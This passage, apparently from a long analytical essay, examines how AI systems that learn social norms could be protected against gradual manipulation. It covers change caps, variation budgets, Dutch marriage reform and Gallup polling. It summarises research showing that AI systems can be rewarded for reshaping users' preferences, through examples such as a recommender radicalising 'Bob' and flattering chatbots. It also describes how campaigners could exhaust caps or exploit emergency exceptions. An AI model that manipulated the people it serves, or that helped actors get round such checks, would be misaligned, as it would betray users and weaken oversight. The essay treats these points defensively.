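The United States has largely abandoned its equivalent. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever took them. It stated that serious harm can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". A timeline by Harvard EELP, Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, shows that the White House's environmental council narrowed its rules in 2020, restored the definition of cumulative impacts in 2022 and removed all its rules on environmental review in 2025. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2025 that agencies need not consider the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place.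 *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, 2026) reports the federal energy regulator's announcement in June 2026 that it would cut back its reviews of cumulative effects.

A developer could weaken a change cap in small steps just as easily, for example by raising it from 2 points a year to 2.5 and later to 3. To guard against this, the developer could publish the original cap beside the current one.

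### Choices in designing a cap

A yearly cap of 2 points that resets every January would let a norm rise by 2 points in the last quarter of one year and by 2 more in the first quarter of the next. A rolling cap prevents this by comparing the norm with its value a year earlier. Australia's rule uses a rolling cap and doesn't let investors save up unused allowance. If a value learner did allow saving, it would permit a 10-point jump after five years without change. Even a rolling yearly cap exposes a campaign later than a cap of half a point per quarter does, because the system can use the whole year's allowance early. In the worked example, reviewers would get the case in quarter 9 instead of quarter 7.

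The association could push four related norms at once: reading messages, tracking phones, recording keystrokes and switching on webcams. If each norm had a separate cap of 2 points a year, all four could rise by 10 points in five years. A joint cap of 4 points a year would halve the combined movement, but the association could then use all 4 points on reading messages. Using both kinds of cap would halve the combined movement and still hold each norm to 2 points a year.

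Someone still has to decide which norms belong together. British courts face a similar question when property developers split a planning application. According to Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one*, the courts treat projects as one if each is an integral part of a larger development that is bound to follow. An AI developer might group practices that employers usually adopt together, although it's harder to tell which changes in public opinion are bound to follow.

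*Net or gross movement.* If a norm rises by 2 points, falls by 2 and rises by 2 again, its net movement is 2 points and its gross movement is 6. Australia's rule counts net movement. In ASIC's example, a shareholder has 19.9 percent in January and drops to 19 percent when the company issues new shares. The shareholder may still buy 3.9 percent in July, because the resulting 22.9 percent is only 3 points above the January figure. For norms, a net cap lets the system correct a mistaken update without using up more allowance, whereas a gross cap would count both the mistake and the correction. But a net cap can permit a fairly large rise after a temporary dip.

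*Direction.* A developer may want to let the held norm for reading messages fall by up to 4 points a year but rise by only 2, believing it safer to protect privacy too much than too little. These unequal limits bias the held norm downward. If opinion alternates between 30 and 34 from year to year, the held norm will alternate between 30 and 32, averaging 1 point below average opinion. The developer must also decide which direction is safer, and people often disagree about that.

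Reviewers must be able to override the cap when a norm changes suddenly. If a pandemic cut acceptance of handshakes from 90 points to 20, a system limited to 2 points a year would need 35 years to catch up. European law sets strict conditions for a comparable exception. In a case about keeping Belgian nuclear power stations open, the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may skip an environmental assessment to protect its electricity supply only if it shows that the threat to supply is reasonably probable and the project is urgent enough to justify the exemption. The country must also consider another form of assessment, publish its reasons and inform the European Commission.

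American guidance from January 2026 is much looser. According to Harvard EELP, it suggests that agencies consider shortened procedures in emergencies, including economic crises and any emergency the president declares. The Interior Department has used a declared energy emergency to speed up reviews of fossil fuel and mining projects. With an exception this broad, the employers' association could try to get around the cap by presenting a wave of office thefts as an emergency. A developer could require evidence that the facts have changed and let any emergency update lapse after, say, six months unless reviewers renew it.

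### Variation budgets

Researchers who study online learning, in which a system learns while it acts, use a measure that is easy to confuse with a change cap. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, consider a gambler who picks one of *K* slot machines in each of *T* rounds. The machines' average payouts can change over time. For each pair of consecutive rounds, take the largest change in any machine's average payout. The *variation budget* *V* is an upper limit on the sum of these changes:

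sum over all rounds of (largest change in any average payout) ≤ *V*

The gambler's *regret* is how much less they win, on average, than someone who always knew which machine was best. Besbes and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even the best strategy has a regret that grows roughly as the cube root of *K* × *V* × *T*². Eight times as much change therefore roughly doubles the minimum regret. If *V* grows in proportion to *T*, the average regret per round never shrinks to zero, however long the gambler plays.

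The variation budget is an assumption about how much the payouts change, and it does nothing to limit them. If they change by more than *V*, the guarantee no longer holds. A change cap limits how far the system's held norm can move, but public opinion can still move freely. A variation budget of 20 points over ten years would also permit a 20-point jump in the first quarter, while a cap of 2 points a year would not. The budget counts gross movement, so a rise of 10 points followed by a fall of 10 uses up all 20.

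Mistaking one for the other could give a developer false confidence. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that three ways of forgetting old data (restarting at intervals, keeping only recent observations, and discounting older ones) all achieve the best possible growth rate for regret when total change stays within the budget. A value learner with such a guarantee would follow the association's campaign just as efficiently.

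The theory is still useful for setting a cap, because it shows how much depends on knowing the normal amount of change. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) tests a method that doesn't require knowing the budget, and in simulations its regret was much lower than that of a method using a fixed window of recent data. But Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proves that no single strategy can do as well for every budget as a strategy designed with that budget known in advance. A developer choosing a cap also has to estimate normal change, probably from old polls. If a campaign was already under way when those polls were taken, the estimate will be too high and so will the cap.

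### Objections to a cap

A cap may hold back changes that people have good reason to make, including reforms that most would later admire. In the worked example, however, the delay is limited because reviewers get the case whenever the held norm falls more than 3 points behind confirmed opinion, and they can approve the whole change at once. A sudden jump reaches them as quickly as it would without a cap.

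The main drawback is the extra time reviewers would need. If norms moved randomly by about 1 point a quarter, roughly one in three would move more than 2 points in a given year. Many of these would eventually open a gap of 3 points. A developer who can't do the extra reviews would have to raise the cap, at least for norms that usually move quickly.

A hostile actor could also use up the allowance, most simply by pushing the norm 2 points every year. That would take it from 30 to 50 in ten years and to 70 in twenty. The cap can't prevent this, so it needs to be paired with a limit on total change from a fixed baseline. If that limit were 10 points from the value recorded at launch, reviewers would get the case after about five years.

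Under a joint cap, an actor could instead use up the allowance to block a change in another norm. Suppose employees are turning against phone tracking, and the association stirs up a change in attitudes to webcams early in the year. The system may then have no allowance left for phone tracking. The blocked change would still open a gap, which would reach reviewers once it exceeded 3 points. Reserving part of the joint allowance for each norm would reduce the harm in the meantime.

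The last objection is that publishing the cap lets campaigners know how fast they can safely go. Secrecy would probably not help for long, because anyone who tested the system every quarter could see how quickly its answers changed. In Australia, where everyone knows the limit, most investors went at about half the permitted speed rather than treating the limit as a target, though they may have done so to avoid attention.

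A developer who investigates only norms that move at exactly the permitted speed would miss a campaign that gains 1.5 points a year, or 15 points in ten years. If reviewers instead received a random sample of all norms that had risen for several years in a row, at any speed, campaigners could not be sure of avoiding review at any pace.

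## Telling norm erosion from gradual moral progress

Fixed baselines, change caps and cumulative-drift monitors measure how far or how fast a norm moves, but not whether the move is an improvement. A 10-point check responds the same way to a rise in acceptance of employers reading staff messages as to a rise in acceptance of fathers taking long parental leave. Reformers have often worked by small steps too, sometimes because nothing larger would have passed.

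### The law of small change

In April 2001 the Netherlands became the first country where same-sex couples could marry. In *Small Change*, the Dutch legal scholar Kees Waaldijk describes the laws that led up to this and proposes a "law of small change" to explain them. Under this rule, a legislature passes a measure that advances the acceptance of homosexuality only if people see the measure as small, or if the legislature softens it with a provision that reinforces disapproval.

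From 1979, Dutch lawmakers gave unmarried couples more and more of the rights of married ones, in areas such as rent, income tax, immigration and state pensions. The changes covered all unmarried couples, so parliament didn't need a separate law for same-sex couples. In 1998 it introduced registered partnership, which was almost identical to marriage but had less favourable rules on children, foreigners and pensions. The government then began removing most of these exceptions. In September 2000 the Lower House voted by 109 to 33 to open marriage to same-sex couples, and by then only one national rule of marriage law was still in dispute. When a married woman gave birth, her husband automatically became the child's legal father, but under the new law her wife would have to adopt the child.

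Waaldijk observes that by then the debate could focus on whether anyone had an acceptable argument against reducing the legal differences a little further. Registered partnership had become the baseline, so opponents had to explain why marriage went too far beyond it, and hardly anyone was comparing marriage with the law of 1979.

The process arguably qualifies as a salami campaign. Lawmakers in 1979 would almost certainly have refused the whole change, since the Supreme Court rejected two women's claim to a right to marry in 1990 and the cabinet declined to open marriage to same-sex couples as late as February 1998. Activists and members of parliament also pushed many of the steps in the same direction. But Waaldijk sees an advantage in dividing up the question. In other countries, debates about same-sex marriage were also debates about churches, tax revenue, immigration, pension funds and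 the upbringing of children. The Dutch had dealt with most of these separately and could discuss marriage in an orderly way. Small steps can therefore help people examine a change, even though campaigners can also use them to avoid scrutiny.

Waaldijk sat on the government commission that recommended same-sex marriage in 1997 and voted with its five-to-three majority, so he was not a neutral observer. The law of small change is also hard to refute, because its supporters can describe almost any successful bill as small or find a provision that softens it. Not every country follows the Dutch route. *Incrementalism Revisited* (Hamilton and Sperti, 2023) compares the step-by-step theory with the path to legalisation in Italy, England and Wales, and Northern Ireland, which it describes as taking contrasting approaches.

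### The safeguards applied to American opinion

The polling company Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. Support rose from 27 percent in March 1996 to 71 percent in May 2023, an average of 1.6 points a year, and then fell to 65 percent by May 2026.

Suppose a value learner had followed this series with a fixed-baseline limit of 10 points, and reviewers had approved each flagged change and reset the baseline to the new level. The alarm would have gone off in 2004 (at 42 percent), 2011 (at 53) and 2017 (at 64). A steady rise of 1.6 points a year would set it off about every six years. Three reviews in two decades is not much work, but each time the reviewers would have had to decide whether the change was progress or manipulation.

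The CUSUM monitor would have behaved similarly. It would have raised alarms in 2011 and 2018 if started from the May 2006 reading, with an alarm level of 4 and an allowance of 2 points a year (the half point a quarter used earlier).

A cap of 2 points a year would have had a larger effect. Support rose by less than 2 points a year on average, but by 3 points a year between 2009 and 2018. In the table, the held norm starts at 42 in May 2006, when Gallup's unbroken run of May readings begins. The norm moves only towards a level that two consecutive May readings have reached, and the table assumes that reviewers never approve more than the cap allows.

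| May | Support (percent) | Level reached in both of the last two Mays | Held norm under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44 | No change confirmed | 40 |
| 2011 | 53 | 44 | 42 |
| 2013 | 53 | 50 | 46 |
| 2016 | 61 | 60 | 52 |
| 2018 | 67 | 64 | 56 |
| 2021 | 70 | 67 | 62 |
| 2024 | 69 | 69 | 68 |
| 2026 | 65 | No change confirmed | 68 |

The cap would have kept the system's norm behind public opinion in every year from 2011 to 2024. In 2018 the system would have acted as if 56 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage, when 67 percent did. With a review threshold of 3 points, reviewers would have received the case in 2011, and the harm would have depended on how quickly they decided and what they thought of the change.

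The readings also depend on what else the pollster asks. Gallup found 42 percent support for same-sex marriage in May 2004, when it asked about gay rights first, but only 32 percent in July, when it didn't. The two polls also used different words for the couples, but when Gallup tested each wording on half the sample in 2006, the results differed by only 3 points. Question order alone could probably bring the measured change in a norm close to a 10-point limit.

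According to Fortune (2026), most of the recent fall in support for same-sex marriage comes from Republicans, only 37 percent of whom now think it should be legal. A system with a breadth requirement might therefore ignore the fall. That would be sensible if an organised campaign had targeted one party's voters, but unfair to those voters if they had reconsidered on their own.

The share of people who told Gallup that changing one's gender is morally acceptable fell from 46 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2026, which is also 1.6 points a year. Many people who think the rise in support for same-sex marriage was progress regard this fall as a loss, and many others hold the opposite view of both changes.

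### Looking at how the change came about

Reviewers could look at how a change happened, as well as its size and speed. The table applies six possible tests to the Dutch reform and to the Communist takeover of Hungary, which gave salami tactics their name.

| Test | Same-sex marriage in the Netherlands | Communist takeover of Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the people behind it declare their aim? | Yes. Couples went to court for the right to marry, and the Lower House called for it in 1996 | No. The party discussed its aim only at its own meetings |
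| Did its supporters act independently? | Largely. They included couples, more than 100 local authorities and members of three governing parties | Mostly not. One party directed the steps, with Soviet troops in the country |
| Did support survive disclosure? | Yes. The aim was public well before the final votes | Probably not. The party expected its aim to alarm its partners |
| Could people reverse it? | Yes, by electing a different parliament | No. The party controlled the security service and aimed at dictatorship |
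| Would people have accepted the total change at the start? | Probably not in 1979 | No. The party won 17 percent of the vote in 1945 |
| Did people endorse it afterwards? | Most supported the law when it passed | Unknown, because people could not safely object |

The cases differ clearly on the first four tests, but they are unusually easy cases, and each test has weaknesses.

One possible test is whether the people seeking a change declare their aim. Boris Dittrich, the member of parliament who first sponsored the Dutch marriage law, saw the partnerships of 1998 as a step forward but not enough. Anyone who followed the debate could see what such supporters wanted. But people sometimes hide their aims for good reasons, as gay rights campaigners might in a country that imprisons them. Dishonest campaigners can also declare a misleading aim. The employers' association could say it wanted to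 protect staff from harassment without mentioning that it wanted to read everyone's messages.

Support for a change is stronger evidence when it comes from independent sources. If ten organisations call for more monitoring and the association pays all of them, their support amounts to one opinion. A breadth requirement doesn't detect this, because it only counts the groups whose opinions changed, regardless of who influenced them. Reviewers could ask who funded the research, advertisements and surveys behind a change. Coordination isn't proof of manipulation, though, since reformers coordinate too. For example, a popular gay magazine supported the two Dutch men who went to court for the right to marry.

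Reviewers could run an experiment to test whether support for a changed norm depends on people not knowing about the campaign behind it. Pollsters would tell half of a sample who had campaigned for the change and what the campaigners ultimately wanted, then compare the two halves. Suppose 36 percent of the people who weren't told accept employers reading employees' messages, but only 31 percent of those who were told do. With 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so some of the support probably depends on not knowing about the campaign. The results could mislead, because people may reject a good idea if they dislike its sponsor, and people whom a campaign has thoroughly persuaded may keep their new opinion whatever they learn about it. The experiment is also only a proposal, and a developer would have to try it out before relying on it.

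Reversibility alone is a poor test for telling norm erosion from moral progress, because almost any lasting reform becomes harder to undo as people build their lives around it. Repealing same-sex marriage, for example, would harm couples who had already married. A better version of the test is whether people keep the means to object, such as elections, courts and a free press. Letting employers read staff messages does badly on this version, because they can also find out which employees are organising against the practice.

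### Why neither the earlier nor the later public can decide alone

The tests based on what people thought at the start and afterwards look like the most democratic of the six, but they can produce opposite results for the same change.

In 1996, 68 percent of Americans opposed legal recognition of same-sex marriage. The public of 1996 would have rejected the reform, while the public of 2023 would have easily approved it. If the employers' association secretly manipulated opinion until acceptance of reading staff messages rose from 30 to 60, the public at the start would also have refused the change and the public at the end would accept it.

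The public before a change would usually reject it and the public after would approve, whether the change came from reform or manipulation. A developer who required approval from both publics would block almost every major reform, including those that people arrived at through honest argument, while one who accepted approval from either would let through any campaign that succeeded in changing people's minds. The earlier public hasn't heard the arguments or lived with the change, and the campaign may have shaped the later public's judgment.

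The public of 2026 isn't made up of the same people as the public of 1996. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78 percent of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52 percent of those aged 55 or over. Everyone in the older group was at least 25 in 1996, when only 27 percent of all adults were in favour, so many of them have probably changed their minds. Most of the younger group had not been born by then, so those who endorse the new norm can't report having reconsidered the old one.

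"Afterwards" also has no obvious date. Support was higher in 2023 than in 2026, and nobody knows what it will be in 2040, so a developer who waited for a final verdict would wait indefinitely.

### AI systems that influence the preferences they serve

The choice between earlier and later preferences matters even more if the AI system can change people's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the *Markov decision process*, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. In each situation *s* the system takes an action *a*, which leads with some probability to a new situation *s*′ and earns a reward. The rule for calculating rewards normally stays the same.

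Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change the person as well as the situation. Two expressions describe the new model:

- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*′ and cognitive state θ′.
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for that step, as a person in state θ would judge it.

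The same event can earn a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another, so the designer has to decide which θ to use to evaluate it.

In their example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first he hates them, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each one is worth 100. If leaving him alone is worth nothing, showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps earns:

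−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2)

The total is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it has at least three steps.

| Whose judgment counts | What the best-scoring system does | Most similar existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Turns him into a conspiracy theorist if it has at least three steps | Recommender systems trained over long periods to maximise clicks |
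| Bob's at the end | Turns him into one even if it has only one step | Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one | Learning a person's preferences once, then training a system to satisfy them |
| Every version of Bob | Does nothing | None. Carroll and colleagues propose it |

An AI that judges by people's initial preferences can lock them into views they would otherwise abandon. If Bob started as a conspiracy theorist and later recovered, the AI would try to turn him back. It can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps him in it because it still goes by his original preferences.

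Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the preferences people would have developed without the AI system. They find that each objective either can reward undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is permanent. A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after it than the best they could reach without it.

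These are simple invented examples, not measurements of people, and they match existing training methods only under simplifying assumptions. They show that a method can reward influence, but not how often real systems exert it. Carroll and colleagues do point to flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommendations as behaviour that fits the theory.

They suggest that the model could also cover a society's changing values, with collective preferences in place of one person's. The employers' association might then be unnecessary, because a value learner rewarded for public approval could score higher by shifting the norm itself. Employees who don't mind managers reading their messages are easier to satisfy than employees who do.

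People can also judge two cases differently when the mathematics is the same. Suppose the system persuades Bob to exercise, which he hates at first and later loves. The rewards could be the same as in the conspiracy example, yet many people would approve. A designer who saw only the rewards could not tell the two cases apart.

### Asking for reasons

Some recent proposals would therefore have AI systems record why people hold a value, as well as how many hold it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a ranking of preferences contains no information about what justifies it. If an AI system records only such rankings, a society's move from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary change of taste.

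Written principles alone are not enough to tell norm erosion from moral progress. Edelman and colleagues point out that people asked about their values often reply with slogans such as "Family Values", which may express political loyalty more than a considered view. Lobbyists could also put such slogans into an AI system's instructions if anyone can add to them.

Their alternative, *thick models of value*, gives values and norms more structure. One version would accept a new value only if it demonstrably improved on an old one. The new value might, for example, correct an error or omission, or determine when each of two conflicting values should take priority. A norm might count as better if it helped a group cooperate more reliably. In one existing method, a chatbot interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl considering an abortion. It asks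 them to reflect on what matters in the choice, so the system can record those considerations instead of labels such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

The Dutch reform does fairly well under this approach. Waaldijk notes that once a legislature has declared it wrong to treat people differently because of their sexual orientation, family laws that do so become suspect. Opening marriage to same-sex couples removed an inconsistency that the earlier steps had exposed, and the same reason supported each step.

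The employers' campaign would probably have trouble keeping the same justification throughout. A company might justify reading the messages of an employee suspected of theft by saying that it has no other way to investigate. That reason doesn't support reading everyone's messages, so the association would need a new one. If reviewers saw the reasons for all the earlier steps together, they might notice that the justification kept changing.

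This is an inference from the proposal, which nobody appears to have tested against an organised campaign. A clever campaigner might find a plausible reason for every step. Requiring each value to improve on the one before could also bring back the moving baseline, unless reviewers compared the latest value with the original as well. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations.

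Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, similarly criticize the full-stack proposal as largely descriptive and lacking mechanisms for training or control. They also think Carroll and colleagues' requirement that every version of a person approve would too often prevent a system from acting. In their view, AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, so designers should limit how the systems do so.

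One of these limits concerns what people think afterwards. Let τ be everything that happens during a person's interaction with the system, θ*ₜ* the person's preferences at the end, and *D* a measure of how dissatisfied they are when they look back. The system may follow a course of action only if:

*D*(τ; θ*ₜ*) ≤ ε

The designer chooses ε, the limit on how much regret to tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would have preferred a readily available alternative. Alone, this limit has the same weakness as asking the later public, because a system that changed θ*ₜ* enough could leave the person with no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, including limits on manipulation.

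Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. This could help with the staff messages, because an employee may accept monitoring to keep their job while still valuing privacy as much as ever. If acceptance rose but people's deeper values stayed the same, reviewers would have a reason to doubt that the norm had really changed. But the proposal is a mathematical sketch rather than a working system, and a developer would still have to work out how to measure each kind of preference.

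### Whether review protects the status quo

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract from an AI and moral philosophy workshop, requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. People who accept both requirements may still disagree about which failure is worse.

Those who fear manipulation most can argue that delaying a good reform is easier to correct than adopting a manipulated norm. If reviewers hold back a good reform for a year, its supporters can keep arguing for it and the reviewers can approve it later. But a system that adopts a manipulated norm may spread it through its advice to users, including the people who would have to notice the mistake. On this view, slowing some progress is acceptable because it keeps the public able to judge.

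Their opponents can reply that delay affects people's judgment too, because advice based on the old norm helps to preserve it. Waiting also harms people in the meantime. When the Netherlands gave registered partners equal pension rights in 2000, a compromise let pension funds keep paying some surviving partners less. Waaldijk expected this to affect a few dozen people over the following thirty years or more, which made it a small concession by most standards, though it still mattered to anyone living on the smaller pension.

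Another objection is that review is too lenient on existing norms. The norms in force when a developer launches a system didn't have to pass any of the six tests, and some may be the result of old campaigns. If only changes need justification, people who shaped the current norms have an advantage over those who want to change them.

The objection is strong, but it supports reviewing old norms as well more than it supports abandoning review. A developer could send reviewers a random sample of norms that haven't moved for years and require the same kinds of reasons for keeping them as for changing them. Reviewers could also rank cases by the harm a delay would cause. For example, a delay in recognising a couple's relationship might leave someone without a pension, while a delay in letting employers read messages mainly inconveniences the employers. This ranking requires moral judgment, which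 reviewers should state openly so that others can challenge it.

The developer should also settle the rules before knowing which way opinion will move. During the long rise in support for same-sex marriage, opponents might have welcomed a 2-point cap and supporters might have resented it. If support continues to fall, those reactions could easily reverse.
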